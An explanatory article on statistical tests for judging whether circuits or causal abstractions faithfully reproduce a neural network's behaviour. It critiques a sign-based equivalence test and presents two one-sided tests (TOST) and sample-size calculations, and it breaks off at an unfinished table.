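# Equivalence and independence tests for causal abstractions and circuits of neural networks

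## The claim under test: a simpler model that behaves like the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. Anyone with the network's weights can write out every multiplication it performs, but a person would learn very little from a list of a hundred million multiplications. Researchers therefore look for something smaller that behaves the same way on some task, either a short algorithm or a small part of the network.

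Equivalence tests and independence tests are statistical procedures for judging whether researchers have found a simpler model that behaves like the network. Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the simpler model and the whole network perform alike to within a stated tolerance, and an independence test to check whether the parts of the network outside the simpler model still carry information about the behaviour.

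The simpler model may be a separate causal model, together with a mapping between its variables and parts of the network. It may also be a circuit, a subnetwork that the researcher runs with everything else disabled. Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that evaluations of the two have the same statistical form. In both, the researcher samples an input and a manipulation of the network's internals, scores the result, and estimates the average score over all the inputs and manipulations the claim covers.

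### Reading a network as a causal model

A causal model has variables, a range of values for each, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network has this form. In Asiaee's small example, an input X feeds a first hidden layer H1 = f1(X), which feeds a second hidden layer H2 = f2(H1), which feeds the output Y = f3(H2). The variables are X, H1, H2 and Y, and the mechanisms are f1, f2 and f3. These mechanisms are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from how a researcher samples the inputs and manipulations to try.

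Intervening on a causal model means replacing some of its mechanisms and leaving the others unchanged. For instance, a researcher can hold one neuron in H2 at zero for every input and let f3 compute the output from the altered layer. People who study the weather or an economy can rarely do this. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) emphasize that researchers can read and set every internal variable of a network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to a very strict experimental standard.

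An interchange intervention sets an internal variable to a value that the network produced on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the variable's value, then runs the network on a base input, overwrites the variable with the recorded value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The recorded value is at least one that the variable takes in ordinary use, while an arbitrary value such as zero may not be.

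### Intervene then translate, translate then intervene

Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction with a toy task. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second does (Y2), then outputs whether Y1 equals Y2. Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand that solves the task, with eight input neurons, two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and two output neurons.

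An algorithm can give the same answers as the network without explaining it, because the network could compute those answers differently. The explanation also needs an alignment map, which states how the network's states correspond to the algorithm's variables. In the toy case, neurons 1 to 4 of the first hidden layer correspond to Y1 and neurons 5 to 8 to Y2. The larger of the two outputs gives the answer, and the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

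The map must also specify which neuron values count as True. Geiger and colleagues run each input through both models and map the values of neurons 1 to 4 on that input to the value of Y1 on the same input. If two inputs gave the same neuron values but different values of Y1, no consistent map of this kind would exist and the claim would fail at once.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two stay in step under matched interventions. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place. Write N(i) for the values of all the network's variables under an intervention i, and A(j) for the values of all the simpler model's variables under an intervention j. Let τ be the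 alignment map and ω the translation of interventions that goes with it. The consistency condition is then

τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω can translate.

Feeding in an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the formula also covers ordinary behaviour. The idea predates its use on neural networks and builds on proposals that Beckers and Halpern made in 2019 for causal models in general, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

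In one example of the condition, the base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. The source input is a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. The intervention copies the values of neurons 5 to 8 from the source run into the base run. The corresponding step in the algorithm sets Y2 to True and leaves Y1 True, so the algorithm outputs True, and so does the network. Since neither input produces True by itself, this agreement would be an unlikely coincidence if those four neurons did not carry what the alignment map assigns to them.

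The toy task has 3^4 = 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs of a base and a source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Geiger and colleagues published code that checks them all and finds no exception. But when they trained a network on the task instead of setting its weights by hand, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, and they had to use optimisation to find a rotation of the hidden layer that made an alignment possible. Researchers cannot enumerate a language model's inputs and do not expect the condition to hold without exception, so they sample interventions and count how often the network and the simpler model agree.

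Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of matched interchange interventions after which the network and the simpler model give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, uses it as a graded measure of abstraction. If each intervention uses the same input as both base and source, the accuracy is just the rate at which the network and the simpler model agree on ordinary inputs.

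The accuracy depends heavily on which interventions are averaged. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and, in one layer, kept only the 256 of 512 units whose activity varied most. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the reduced network agreed with the original on 99% of trials. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. The two networks were the same in both measurements, so an accuracy means little without the rule for sampling interventions.

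Accuracy also compares only outputs. In a comparison of these methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik describes an extreme case in which the network and the simpler model both have a constant output. The simpler model then scores 100% whatever internal mechanism it contains. An invented mechanism would fail the full consistency condition, because that condition also covers the intermediate variables.

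Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, using only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The closer the network's average performance stays to the original, the better the hypothesis does on the test.

### Circuits, ablation and the complement

A claim about a circuit doesn't need a separate algorithm. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

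Researchers measure success on such a sentence with a task score, a number for how well the output does on one input. To predict the next word, the network computes a number called a logit for every candidate, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues use the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the score, which is positive when the network gives the right name the higher probability. The score is also the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a score of 3 means that "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". Here m(x) denotes the network's score on the prompt x. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over these prompts, the mean of m(x) was 3.56, and the network gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

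Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 heads do most of this computation. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out a task. It consists of nodes (here the heads) and edges (the connections between them).

A circuit cannot run alone because its heads take input from heads outside it, so that input has to be replaced. Ablation replaces a component's output to remove its contribution. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average level of activity. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This mean keeps the information about where names appear but removes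 the information about which name occurs twice.

The replacement can also come from a corrupted copy of the prompt. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the example of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits should make a later year. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the rest of the sentence but removes this constraint.

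We write c(x) for the score on prompt x when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, usually with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the network's MLPs, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) instead describes mean-ablating the MLP neurons outside the circuit for an arithmetic task, while leaving every attention head and every neuron below layer 16 unchanged.

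According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, including those the circuit does not list, which can make a circuit look better than it is. The value of c(x) therefore depends on the ablation scheme as well as the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues show that a circuit claim is a special case of causal abstraction. The simpler model has three variables, which are the input, the output and a switch. When the switch is off, the output is whatever the full network gives. Turning the switch on corresponds to ablating everything outside the circuit, and the output is then the behaviour that the circuit should preserve. The consistency condition holds if the ablated network preserves that behaviour. A circuit claim is less detailed than a claim about a full algorithm, because the three-variable model doesn't describe how the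 circuit works.

The complement is the part of the network that remains when a researcher knocks the circuit out. If the circuit alone performs the task, the complement should do badly at it, but this needs checking. Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the name to the output and expected the score to drop sharply, but it fell by only 5%. Other heads that had not copied the name before now did so.

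A circuit's score alone can be misleading when the network has redundant parts. Suppose a network contains two identical subnetworks in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would match the network perfectly but leave out half of the mechanism.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or simplified model matches the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If GPT-2 small completed some sentence with "John" by mistake, a faithful circuit would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between the network's mean score and the circuit's, which is the mean of c(x). The network's mean was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the network's score.

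Shi and colleagues take the absolute difference between the two scores on each prompt, then average over prompts. Averaging the scores before comparing them can give a very different result. Let d(x) = c(x) - m(x), and suppose a circuit scores 1 too high on half of the prompts and 1 too low on the other half. The mean of d(x), which is the gap between the average scores, is 0, while the mean of |d(x)| is 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that a good overall figure can hide failures on individual inputs in this way.

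### Twenty prompts or two hundred

Every such measure is computed on a finite set of prompts, so the result depends on which prompts were sampled. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit can differ from resampling alone. On sequence-completion tasks, the estimates ranged from 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points of faithfulness. A 5-point shortfall on such a task may therefore be due to a real defect in the circuit or to the choice of prompts.

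Statistical tests are meant for this situation. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher assumes is true and rejects only if the data would be surprising under it. The error rate, α, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, usually set at 0.05. Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true, and it normally grows with the number of prompts. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples, commonly 95%.

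Suppose a researcher has a circuit for the Mary-and-John task and runs the network and the circuit on the same prompts. The network's mean score is 3.0 and the circuit's is 2.8, which correspond to odds of about 20 to 1 and 16 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The per-prompt differences d(x) have a mean of -0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so on many prompts the circuit's score is far more than 0.2 above or below the network's.

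The most familiar test takes as its null hypothesis that the true mean difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a mean over n prompts typically differs from the true mean by about 1.0/√n. The researcher divides the observed mean difference by this amount to get the ratio t. At α = 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant when t is above about 2 or below about −2. For the same nonzero mean difference and standard deviation, t is further from zero when the set of prompts is larger.

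| Number of prompts | Typical error of the mean | t | 95% confidence interval for the mean difference | Difference from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | -0.9 | -0.67 to 0.27 | not significant |
| 200 | 0.07 | -2.8 | -0.34 to -0.06 | significant |

The power of the test also depends on the number of prompts. If the true mean difference is -0.2, a researcher will detect it about one time in seven with 20 prompts and about four times in five with 200.

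The network, the circuit and the observed gap are the same in both rows of the table. A researcher who stopped at 20 prompts might well report that the circuit performs as well as the network, while a colleague who tested 200 would report that it performs worse. Does either result show that the circuit reproduces the network?

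## The sign-based equivalence test for circuits

Neither result does, because the test checks only whether the mean difference is exactly zero, a standard that few circuits could meet with the rest of the network ablated. Shi and colleagues proposed a test with some tolerance. They started from three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs the task as well as the whole network does, the network cannot perform the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary edges. They wrote a null hypothesis and a test for each property. The equivalence test covers the first by comparing c(x) with m(x), and the independence and minimality tests cover the second and third. They also proposed two more lenient tests that compare the circuit with random subnetworks.

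### Counting wins

Shi and colleagues reason that a circuit which reproduces the network should have no systematic advantage or disadvantage. Its score will be a little higher than the network's on some prompts and a little lower on others, as if by chance. Say that the circuit wins on prompt x if d(x) = c(x) - m(x) is above zero. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins about half of the time:

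|P(d(x) > 0) - 1/2| < δ

The experiments use δ = 0.1, so the null hypothesis holds for any true win rate between 40% and 60%. δ limits only how far the win rate can be from 50%, so the two scores can differ by any amount.

To run the test, the researcher scores the network and the circuit on n prompts and counts the wins, k. The test statistic, t = |k/n - 1/2|, is the distance between the observed win rate and one half. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.

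The null hypothesis covers a whole range of win rates, and each gives a different probability. Shi and colleagues use the largest, so that the error rate stays below α whichever win rate in the range is the true one. A lopsided count becomes more likely as the true win rate moves away from one half, so the largest probability is at the edge of the range, where the win rate is 0.6. (The other edge, 0.4, gives the same answer, because the statistic treats wins and losses alike.) If the prompts are independent draws, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, and

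p = Σ C(n, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(n-j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n, and the sum runs over every count j from 0 to n with |j/n - 1/2| ≥ t.

If p is at most α, which Shi and colleagues set at 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the circuit and the network are not equivalent. Otherwise the circuit passes, which means only that the data did not rule out equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it.

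The procedure is a variant of the sign test, one of the oldest statistical tests. John Arbuthnot applied the same idea to London christening records in 1710, counting the years in which boys outnumbered girls.

### Six circuits and four computed win rates

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), so researchers know exactly which components carry out the program. One program reverses a sequence. The other computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are an x.

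Researchers found the other four circuits by studying trained networks. The induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, "ley" should come after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, and the greater-than circuit completes sentences such as the one about a war that began in 1973. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. If the parameters are load, size, files and last, and the documentation has already described load and size, the next name should be files.

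| Circuit | Network | Task score | Replacement for ablated parts | Share of inputs on which the circuit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | compiled transformer | distance from the right output | zeros | omitted |
| Tracr, proportion | compiled transformer | distance from the right output | zeros | omitted |
| Induction | two-layer, attention-only | log probability of the right token | zeros | 0.03 |
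| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | logit difference between the two names | values from a prompt with other names | 0.24 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones | values from a prompt with a year ending in 01 | 0.07 |
| Docstring | four-layer, attention-only | logit of the right name minus the highest logit of a wrong one | values from a prompt with other parameter names | 0.10 |

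All four circuits from trained networks fail. The evaluation set for induction has 40 sequences, so we can reconstruct a p-value if we assume that each sequence counts as one trial. The whole number of wins closest to 3% of 40 is one, which gives t = |1/40 - 1/2| = 0.475. The counts at least this lopsided are 0, 1, 39 and 40. At a win rate of 0.6, the counts of 39 and 40 contribute 40 × 0.6^39 × 0.4 + 0.6^40, and the counts of 0 and 1 add almost nothing. The total is about 0.00000004, so the induction circuit fails by a wide margin.

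The two compiled circuits pass the equivalence test, although the caption of the paper's summary table implies the opposite. In the equivalence row, the compiled circuits have ticks and the other four circuits have crosses. According to the caption, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, which would mean that the compiled circuits differ from their networks. But the appendix reports that the compiled circuits perform identically to their networks and that none of the four circuits from trained networks passed. The ticks only make sense if they mark a pass, which in this test means that the null hypothesis was not rejected. Shi and colleagues kept the same caption in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

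The test also did not produce the two compiled circuits' passes, which follow from how Tracr builds its networks. Shi and colleagues left both circuits out of their table of win rates, explaining that the sign test cannot be applied when the circuit and the full model perform identically. The test rejected every circuit for which they report a win rate, so the experiment doesn't show that it would pass a good circuit based on data.

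### Small differences that fail and large ones that pass

Shi and colleagues infer from the win rates that every circuit except the indirect-object one is much worse than its network. The induction circuit's win rate of 0.03 shows that it is nearly always worse, but not by how much, because the test discards the size of every difference. Four imaginary circuits, each run on 100 prompts, illustrate the problem.

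| Difference from the network, d(x) | Mean of d(x) | Mean of \|d(x)\| | Wins | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 lower on every prompt | -0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | below 10^-22 | fails |
| 5 higher on half, 5 lower on half | 0 | 5 | 50 | 1 | passes |
| 0.1 higher on half, 5 lower on half | -2.45 | 2.55 | 50 | 1 | passes |
| none on any prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 10^-22 | fails |

If the score is a logit difference, a shortfall of 0.01 changes the odds between the two names by about 1%, which a researcher would hardly notice. A shortfall of 5 changes them by a factor of about 150. GPT-2 small's mean score on the Mary-and-John task was 3.56, so a circuit that scores 5 too low on half the prompts would often give the wrong name a higher logit.

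A circuit can err in both directions for ordinary reasons. Suppose the parts of the network that make its score vary from prompt to prompt all lie outside the circuit, and the circuit gives every prompt roughly the same score. If that score is near the median of m(x), the circuit scores higher than the network on about half of the prompts and passes the test, although its score carries no information about which prompts the network does well on.

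The test also becomes more lenient as the circuit becomes more erratic. If d(x) follows a normal distribution, the win rate lies between 40% and 60% exactly when the mean of d(x) is within about a quarter of a standard deviation of zero. The circuit in the earlier example had a mean difference of -0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If those are the true values, its win rate is 42% and it satisfies the null hypothesis. If the standard deviation were 0.2 with the same mean, the circuit would follow the network far more closely, but its win rate would fall to 16% and it would no longer satisfy the null hypothesis.

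The Wilcoxon signed-rank test fixes only part of this problem. It ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. It would reject the circuit in the third row of the table, where every loss is larger than every win. But it would still reject the circuit that is 0.01 lower on every prompt and fail to reject the one that is off by 5 in both directions.

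A win can be a failure of faithfulness. If the network makes a mistake and the circuit gives the right answer, the circuit will normally have the higher task score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends separating the prompts the full network gets right from those it gets wrong and checking agreement in each group. On a prompt the network gets wrong, the circuit agrees only if it returns the same wrong answer. The sign test can miss this kind of disagreement. If a network is wrong on half of its prompts, and a circuit scores higher on all of those and lower on all the others, the win rate is 50% and the circuit passes the test.

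Some circuits outperform their networks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a circuit of 189 attention heads did better alone than the intact model, by 0.89 for one kind of label in the task and by 1.26 for the other under one ablation scheme. Under the null hypothesis of Shi and colleagues, a consistent advantage counts as a departure from equivalence, just as a consistent shortfall does. Their appendix describes the test more loosely, as a check of whether the circuit outperforms the model on at least half of the prompts. A circuit that did so on 90% of prompts would fit that description but fail the test.

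### An identical circuit never wins

The last row of the table shows a more basic fault. A circuit whose score equals the network's on every prompt never wins, because d(x) is never above zero. Its win rate is 0, which is as far from one half as possible. Shi and colleagues write that the null hypothesis is true for the compiled circuits, although the sign test can't be applied. But the hypothesis as they wrote it is false for those circuits. They evidently meant that the circuit and the network should be equally likely to beat each other, and the formula expresses that only if there are no ties.

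Applying the formula to the compiled circuits anyway gives different results for the two tasks. For the proportion task, Shi and colleagues used 50 random sequences. With no wins in 50, p is 0.6^50 + 0.4^50, or about 10^-11, so a perfect circuit fails. For the reversal task, they used the six possible orderings of 1, 2 and 3. With no wins in six, p is 0.6^6 + 0.4^6 = 0.051, just above 0.05, so a perfect circuit passes. A circuit that did worse than the network on all six orderings would also have no wins and would pass with the same p-value, because no result on six inputs can make this test reject at α = 0.05.

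The standard way to handle ties is to drop them and apply the test to the remaining prompts. McNemar's test treats agreements similarly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) uses it to compare the predictions of two trained models, so questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the result. For circuits, dropping ties discards the best evidence of equivalence. Suppose a circuit ties with the network on 980 of 1,000 prompts and does slightly worse on the other 20. Without the ties, it has no wins in 20 trials, so p is about 0.00004 and the circuit fails the test.

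Counting each tie as half a win works better. The null hypothesis becomes

|P(d(x) > 0) + ½P(d(x) = 0) - ½| < δ,

which is the same as requiring that the probability of a win and the probability of a loss differ by less than 2δ. An identical circuit now has an adjusted win rate of exactly one half. The circuit with 980 ties and 20 losses has one of 49%, well within the margin.

The researcher can keep the binomial formula by tossing a fair coin to record each tie as a win or a loss. Every prompt is then a trial whose chance of a win is the adjusted win rate, so the p-value from the appendix applies unchanged. On the 50 sequences of the proportion task, an identical circuit would fail only if the tosses produced 13 wins or fewer, or 37 or more, which happens about once in a thousand runs. Because the tosses make the test's result partly random, the researcher should fix the random seed before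 looking at the scores.

Rounding on a computer can also make two calculations that are equal on paper differ in the last decimal place, and the test would count that difference as a win or a loss. A researcher can guard against this by treating any difference below a small threshold as a tie. With a threshold of 0.05, the circuit that is 0.01 lower on every prompt also passes, as it arguably should. The circuit that is off by 5 in both directions still passes, because its wins and losses balance.

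### The framework in later work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have often evaluated circuits with other measures, and these include some papers that build on the same framework. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) cite Shi and colleagues' tests of preservation, localization and minimality as establishing distinct aspects of a circuit's validity. They look for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. They zero a set of heads and measure how much of the response disappears, then replace the heads' outputs with averages from the opposite condition and measure how closely the response follows the change.

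Both measures record the size of the effect. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, zeroing sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the response. Li and colleagues leave the rest of the network running during these interventions, so there is no isolated circuit whose score c(x) the sign test could compare with m(x). They also caution that their scores do not prove the heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

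*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different null hypothesis, that the explanation could have arisen from random computation. The researcher randomises the network, for example by resetting its weights, applies the same method for finding circuits, and records how well the resulting circuits match the randomised networks. Rejecting this null hypothesis counts in the circuit's favour, whereas in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, failing to reject the null hypothesis does.

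Anyone repeating the sign test would also have to choose an ablation scheme. Shi and colleagues used one set-up for each circuit, taken from earlier work on automatic circuit discovery, and acknowledge that circuits are not robust to changes in it. The 24% for the indirect-object circuit comes from replacing activations with values from a corrupted prompt, while Wang and colleagues replaced them with means over many sentences.

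The number of sentences used to compute such a mean also matters. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rises as more sentences go into the mean, and that about four are enough to reproduce the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. The post attributes the lower scores to noise in means over very few sentences, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. Changing the ablation in this way can greatly change a win rate if the circuit's scores are close to the network's. For example, if a circuit scores 0.01 lower than the network on every prompt, a new ablation scheme that raises all of the circuit's scores by 0.02 changes its win rate from 0 to 100%.

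### How often the test misses a real difference

Shi and colleagues note as limitations that the desired outcome of this test is to keep the null hypothesis, and that they did not study its Type II error, the probability of keeping a false null hypothesis. In an equivalence test, this is the probability that a circuit passes when it should fail.

The binomial formula gives this probability for any true win rate and number of prompts. Suppose the indirect-object circuit's true win rate is 24%, far outside the range from 40% to 60%. With 20 prompts, the test rejects only if the circuit wins on at most 3 or at least 17 of them, so it passes about three times in four. With 100 prompts, the test rejects at 31 wins or fewer, and the circuit passes only about 4% of the time. A researcher could therefore make the circuit more likely to pass by running fewer prompts.

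## Tests in which equivalence has to be shown

Shi and colleagues took equivalence as the null hypothesis, so a circuit is more likely to pass if researchers test it on fewer prompts. Researchers keep a null hypothesis unless the data strongly contradict it, and data from a small sample rarely do. The error rate α doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how often researchers reject an equivalent circuit.

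The same mistake is common outside interpretability. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe reading a non-significant result as "no difference" as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. They point out that either there is no meaningful difference, or there is one and the sample was too small or too variable to reveal it.

The remedy is to swap the hypotheses. Let μ be the true mean of d(x) = c(x) - m(x) over all the prompts that the claim covers. The researcher starts from the assumption that the circuit and the network differ by at least the margin, and tries to reject it:

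null hypothesis: |μ| ≥ δ; alternative: |μ| < δ.

Now α limits how often a researcher declares a circuit equivalent when it isn't. A researcher with too few prompts can't claim equivalence. The margin δ is in units of the task score, not a distance between win rates as in the sign test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, bases δ on the smallest effect of interest. Choosing that effect for a circuit is a separate problem, so the examples below just use margins of 0.5 and 0.3.

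### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure for showing equivalence is TOST (two one-sided tests), in which one test rules out that the circuit scores too far below its network and the other that it scores too far above. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the procedure to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs the generic much as it absorbs the original.

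The shortfall test has the null hypothesis μ ≤ -δ, and the excess test has the null hypothesis μ ≥ δ. Write d̄ for the observed mean difference over n prompts and s for the standard deviation of the differences. The two statistics are

t(shortfall) = (d̄ + δ) / (s/√n) and t(excess) = (d̄ - δ) / (s/√n).

At α = 0.05 and with a large sample, the researcher rejects a shortfall if the first statistic is above about 1.65, and rejects an excess if the second is below about -1.65. The circuit counts as equivalent only if the researcher rejects both. The overall p-value is the larger of the two.

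TOST doesn't need the stricter thresholds that researchers normally use when they run several tests. Those thresholds compensate for the extra chance of a false positive that each test adds, but TOST declares equivalence only if both of its tests reject. Suppose a circuit falls short by δ or more on average. Declaring it equivalent would require wrongly rejecting the shortfall hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α, and requiring the excess test to reject as well can't make this error more likely. The same argument applies to a circuit that scores too high. Since a circuit's average can't be both too low and too high, the overall false positive rate is at most α.

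The researcher can also run this test by computing a 90% confidence interval for μ and declaring equivalence if the whole interval lies between -δ and δ. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its tail. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting this interval with the margin, so readers can see the direction of any remaining difference and judge how much the conclusion depends on δ.

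In the earlier example, the circuit's scores were 0.2 below the network's on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Number of prompts | 90% confidence interval for μ | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | -0.59 to 0.19 | not shown | not shown |
| 200 | -0.32 to -0.08 | equivalent | not shown |

With 200 prompts and δ = 0.5, the shortfall statistic is (-0.2 + 0.5)/0.071, or about 4.2, and the excess statistic is about -9.9. Both are far beyond the threshold. At δ = 0.3, the shortfall statistic is only 1.4, which is below the threshold. With 20 prompts and δ = 0.5, it is 1.3, below the threshold of 1.73 for a sample that small.

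The researcher who ran 200 prompts can therefore report both that the circuit is worse than the network and that it is equivalent to within 0.5. These findings are compatible because the circuit's shortfall is real but smaller than the margin. The researcher who ran 20 prompts can't report either finding.

Knopov and Shvai found a case of this kind when they compared two learning rates for the language model BERT, using 25 pairs of models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from 0.28 to 0.52 percentage points, which excludes zero and lies well within a margin of one point. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is favourable, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01 points. Its upper end was 0.01 points above the margin, so equivalence was not shown.

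Positive and negative differences can still cancel when the hypotheses are reversed. With 1,000 prompts, the earlier circuit that is 5 too high on half of them and 5 too low on the rest would pass TOST at δ = 0.5 nearly nine times in ten. A researcher who cares about individual prompts can instead test the mean of |d(x)|, which needs only a single one-sided test because it can't be negative. If the differences in the running example follow a normal distribution, the mean of |d(x)| is about 0.81, and the circuit that passed on 200 prompts would fail this stricter requirement.

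### How many prompts equivalence takes

The number of prompts now matters in the opposite way, because with too few of them even a perfect circuit can't pass. Suppose that μ is exactly zero and that d(x) has standard deviation σ. For 80% power at α = 0.05, Knopov and Shvai's approximation, adapted to scores taken on the same prompts, requires

n ≥ (2.93 × σ/δ)².

Here 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, the threshold for each one-sided test, and 1.28, the normal quantile that leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. Their formula has an extra factor of 2 because they compare two separately trained groups of models. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

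A circuit with a real but tolerable shortfall needs more, since the researcher has to distinguish its shortfall from the margin. For σ = 1, the formula and its counterpart for a nonzero mean give these numbers:

| Margin δ | Prompts for 80% power if μ = 0 | Prompts for 80% power if μ = -0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 619 |
| 0.1 | 857 | none suffices, as the circuit is not equivalent |

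If the true shortfall is 0.2, the test on the example's 200 prompts had only about a 41% chance of establishing equivalence at δ = 0.3, so we can conclude little about the circuit from the test's failure to do so.

The sign test can be reversed in the same way. The null hypothesis is then that the win rate differs from one half by at least 0.1, and the researcher declares equivalence if the 90% interval for the win rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In the normal approximation, the interval's half-width at a win rate of one half is 1.645 × 0.5/√n. With 40 prompts this is 0.13, so even exactly 20 wins would not establish equivalence. The induction circuit's evaluation set has 40 sequences, so no result on it could have passed this test.

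A circuit needs at least about 68 prompts to pass the reversed test, and with that few it passes only if its wins and losses balance exactly. An exact binomial calculation puts the minimum in the mid-seventies. For 80% power when the true win rate is one half, the researcher needs about 214 prompts. A circuit with a true win rate of 24% usually passed the original test on 20 prompts, but it can never pass the reversed test on so few. On 100 prompts it would need between 49 and 51 wins, which is practically impossible at that win rate.

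These calculations require a value for σ, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested this practice on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. For the pilot, they drew five models for each of two groups. They then used the formula to choose the size of the main experiment and drew that many new models. The main experiment established equivalence in 60% to 66% of repetitions, although they had aimed for 80%. A pilot is more likely to underestimate the variance than overestimate it, and it often misses the rare bad runs. When they replaced the pilot's estimate with an upper confidence bound, the rate rose to between 78% and 80%, but the main experiment needed about 50% more models.

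Rare failures can also invalidate the test. Suppose a circuit matches the network almost perfectly on 90% of prompts but scores 5.5 lower on the other 10%. The true mean difference is about -0.55, which is outside a margin of 0.5. A sample of 20 prompts contains none of the failures about 12% of the time, and the researcher then sees tiny differences with tiny variance and declares equivalence. The real error rate is therefore at least 12%, not the nominal 5%. Knopov and Shvai give the same warning about training runs that occasionally fail outright, and add that a short pilot without failures doesn't rule out failures in later runs.

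### Asking only that the circuit is not worse

A non-inferiority test is the one of TOST's two one-sided tests that checks for a shortfall. Its null hypothesis is μ ≤ -δ, and a researcher who rejects it concludes that the simplified model is not worse than the network by more than the margin δ. When μ is zero, the test needs about 28% fewer prompts than TOST to reach 80% power.

Non-inferiority is the right standard for compressing a network to save money, where a better score is welcome, but the wrong one for faithfulness. The in-context-learning circuit that alone outscored the intact model by 0.89 on one kind of label would pass a non-inferiority test at any positive margin, given a large enough sample. It would fail TOST at δ = 0.5, which is the correct result because the circuit omits parts that evidently lower the intact model's score.

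### What counts as one observation

The n in these formulas is a number of independent observations, and what counts as one depends on how general the claim is.

| Claim | One observation |
|---|---|
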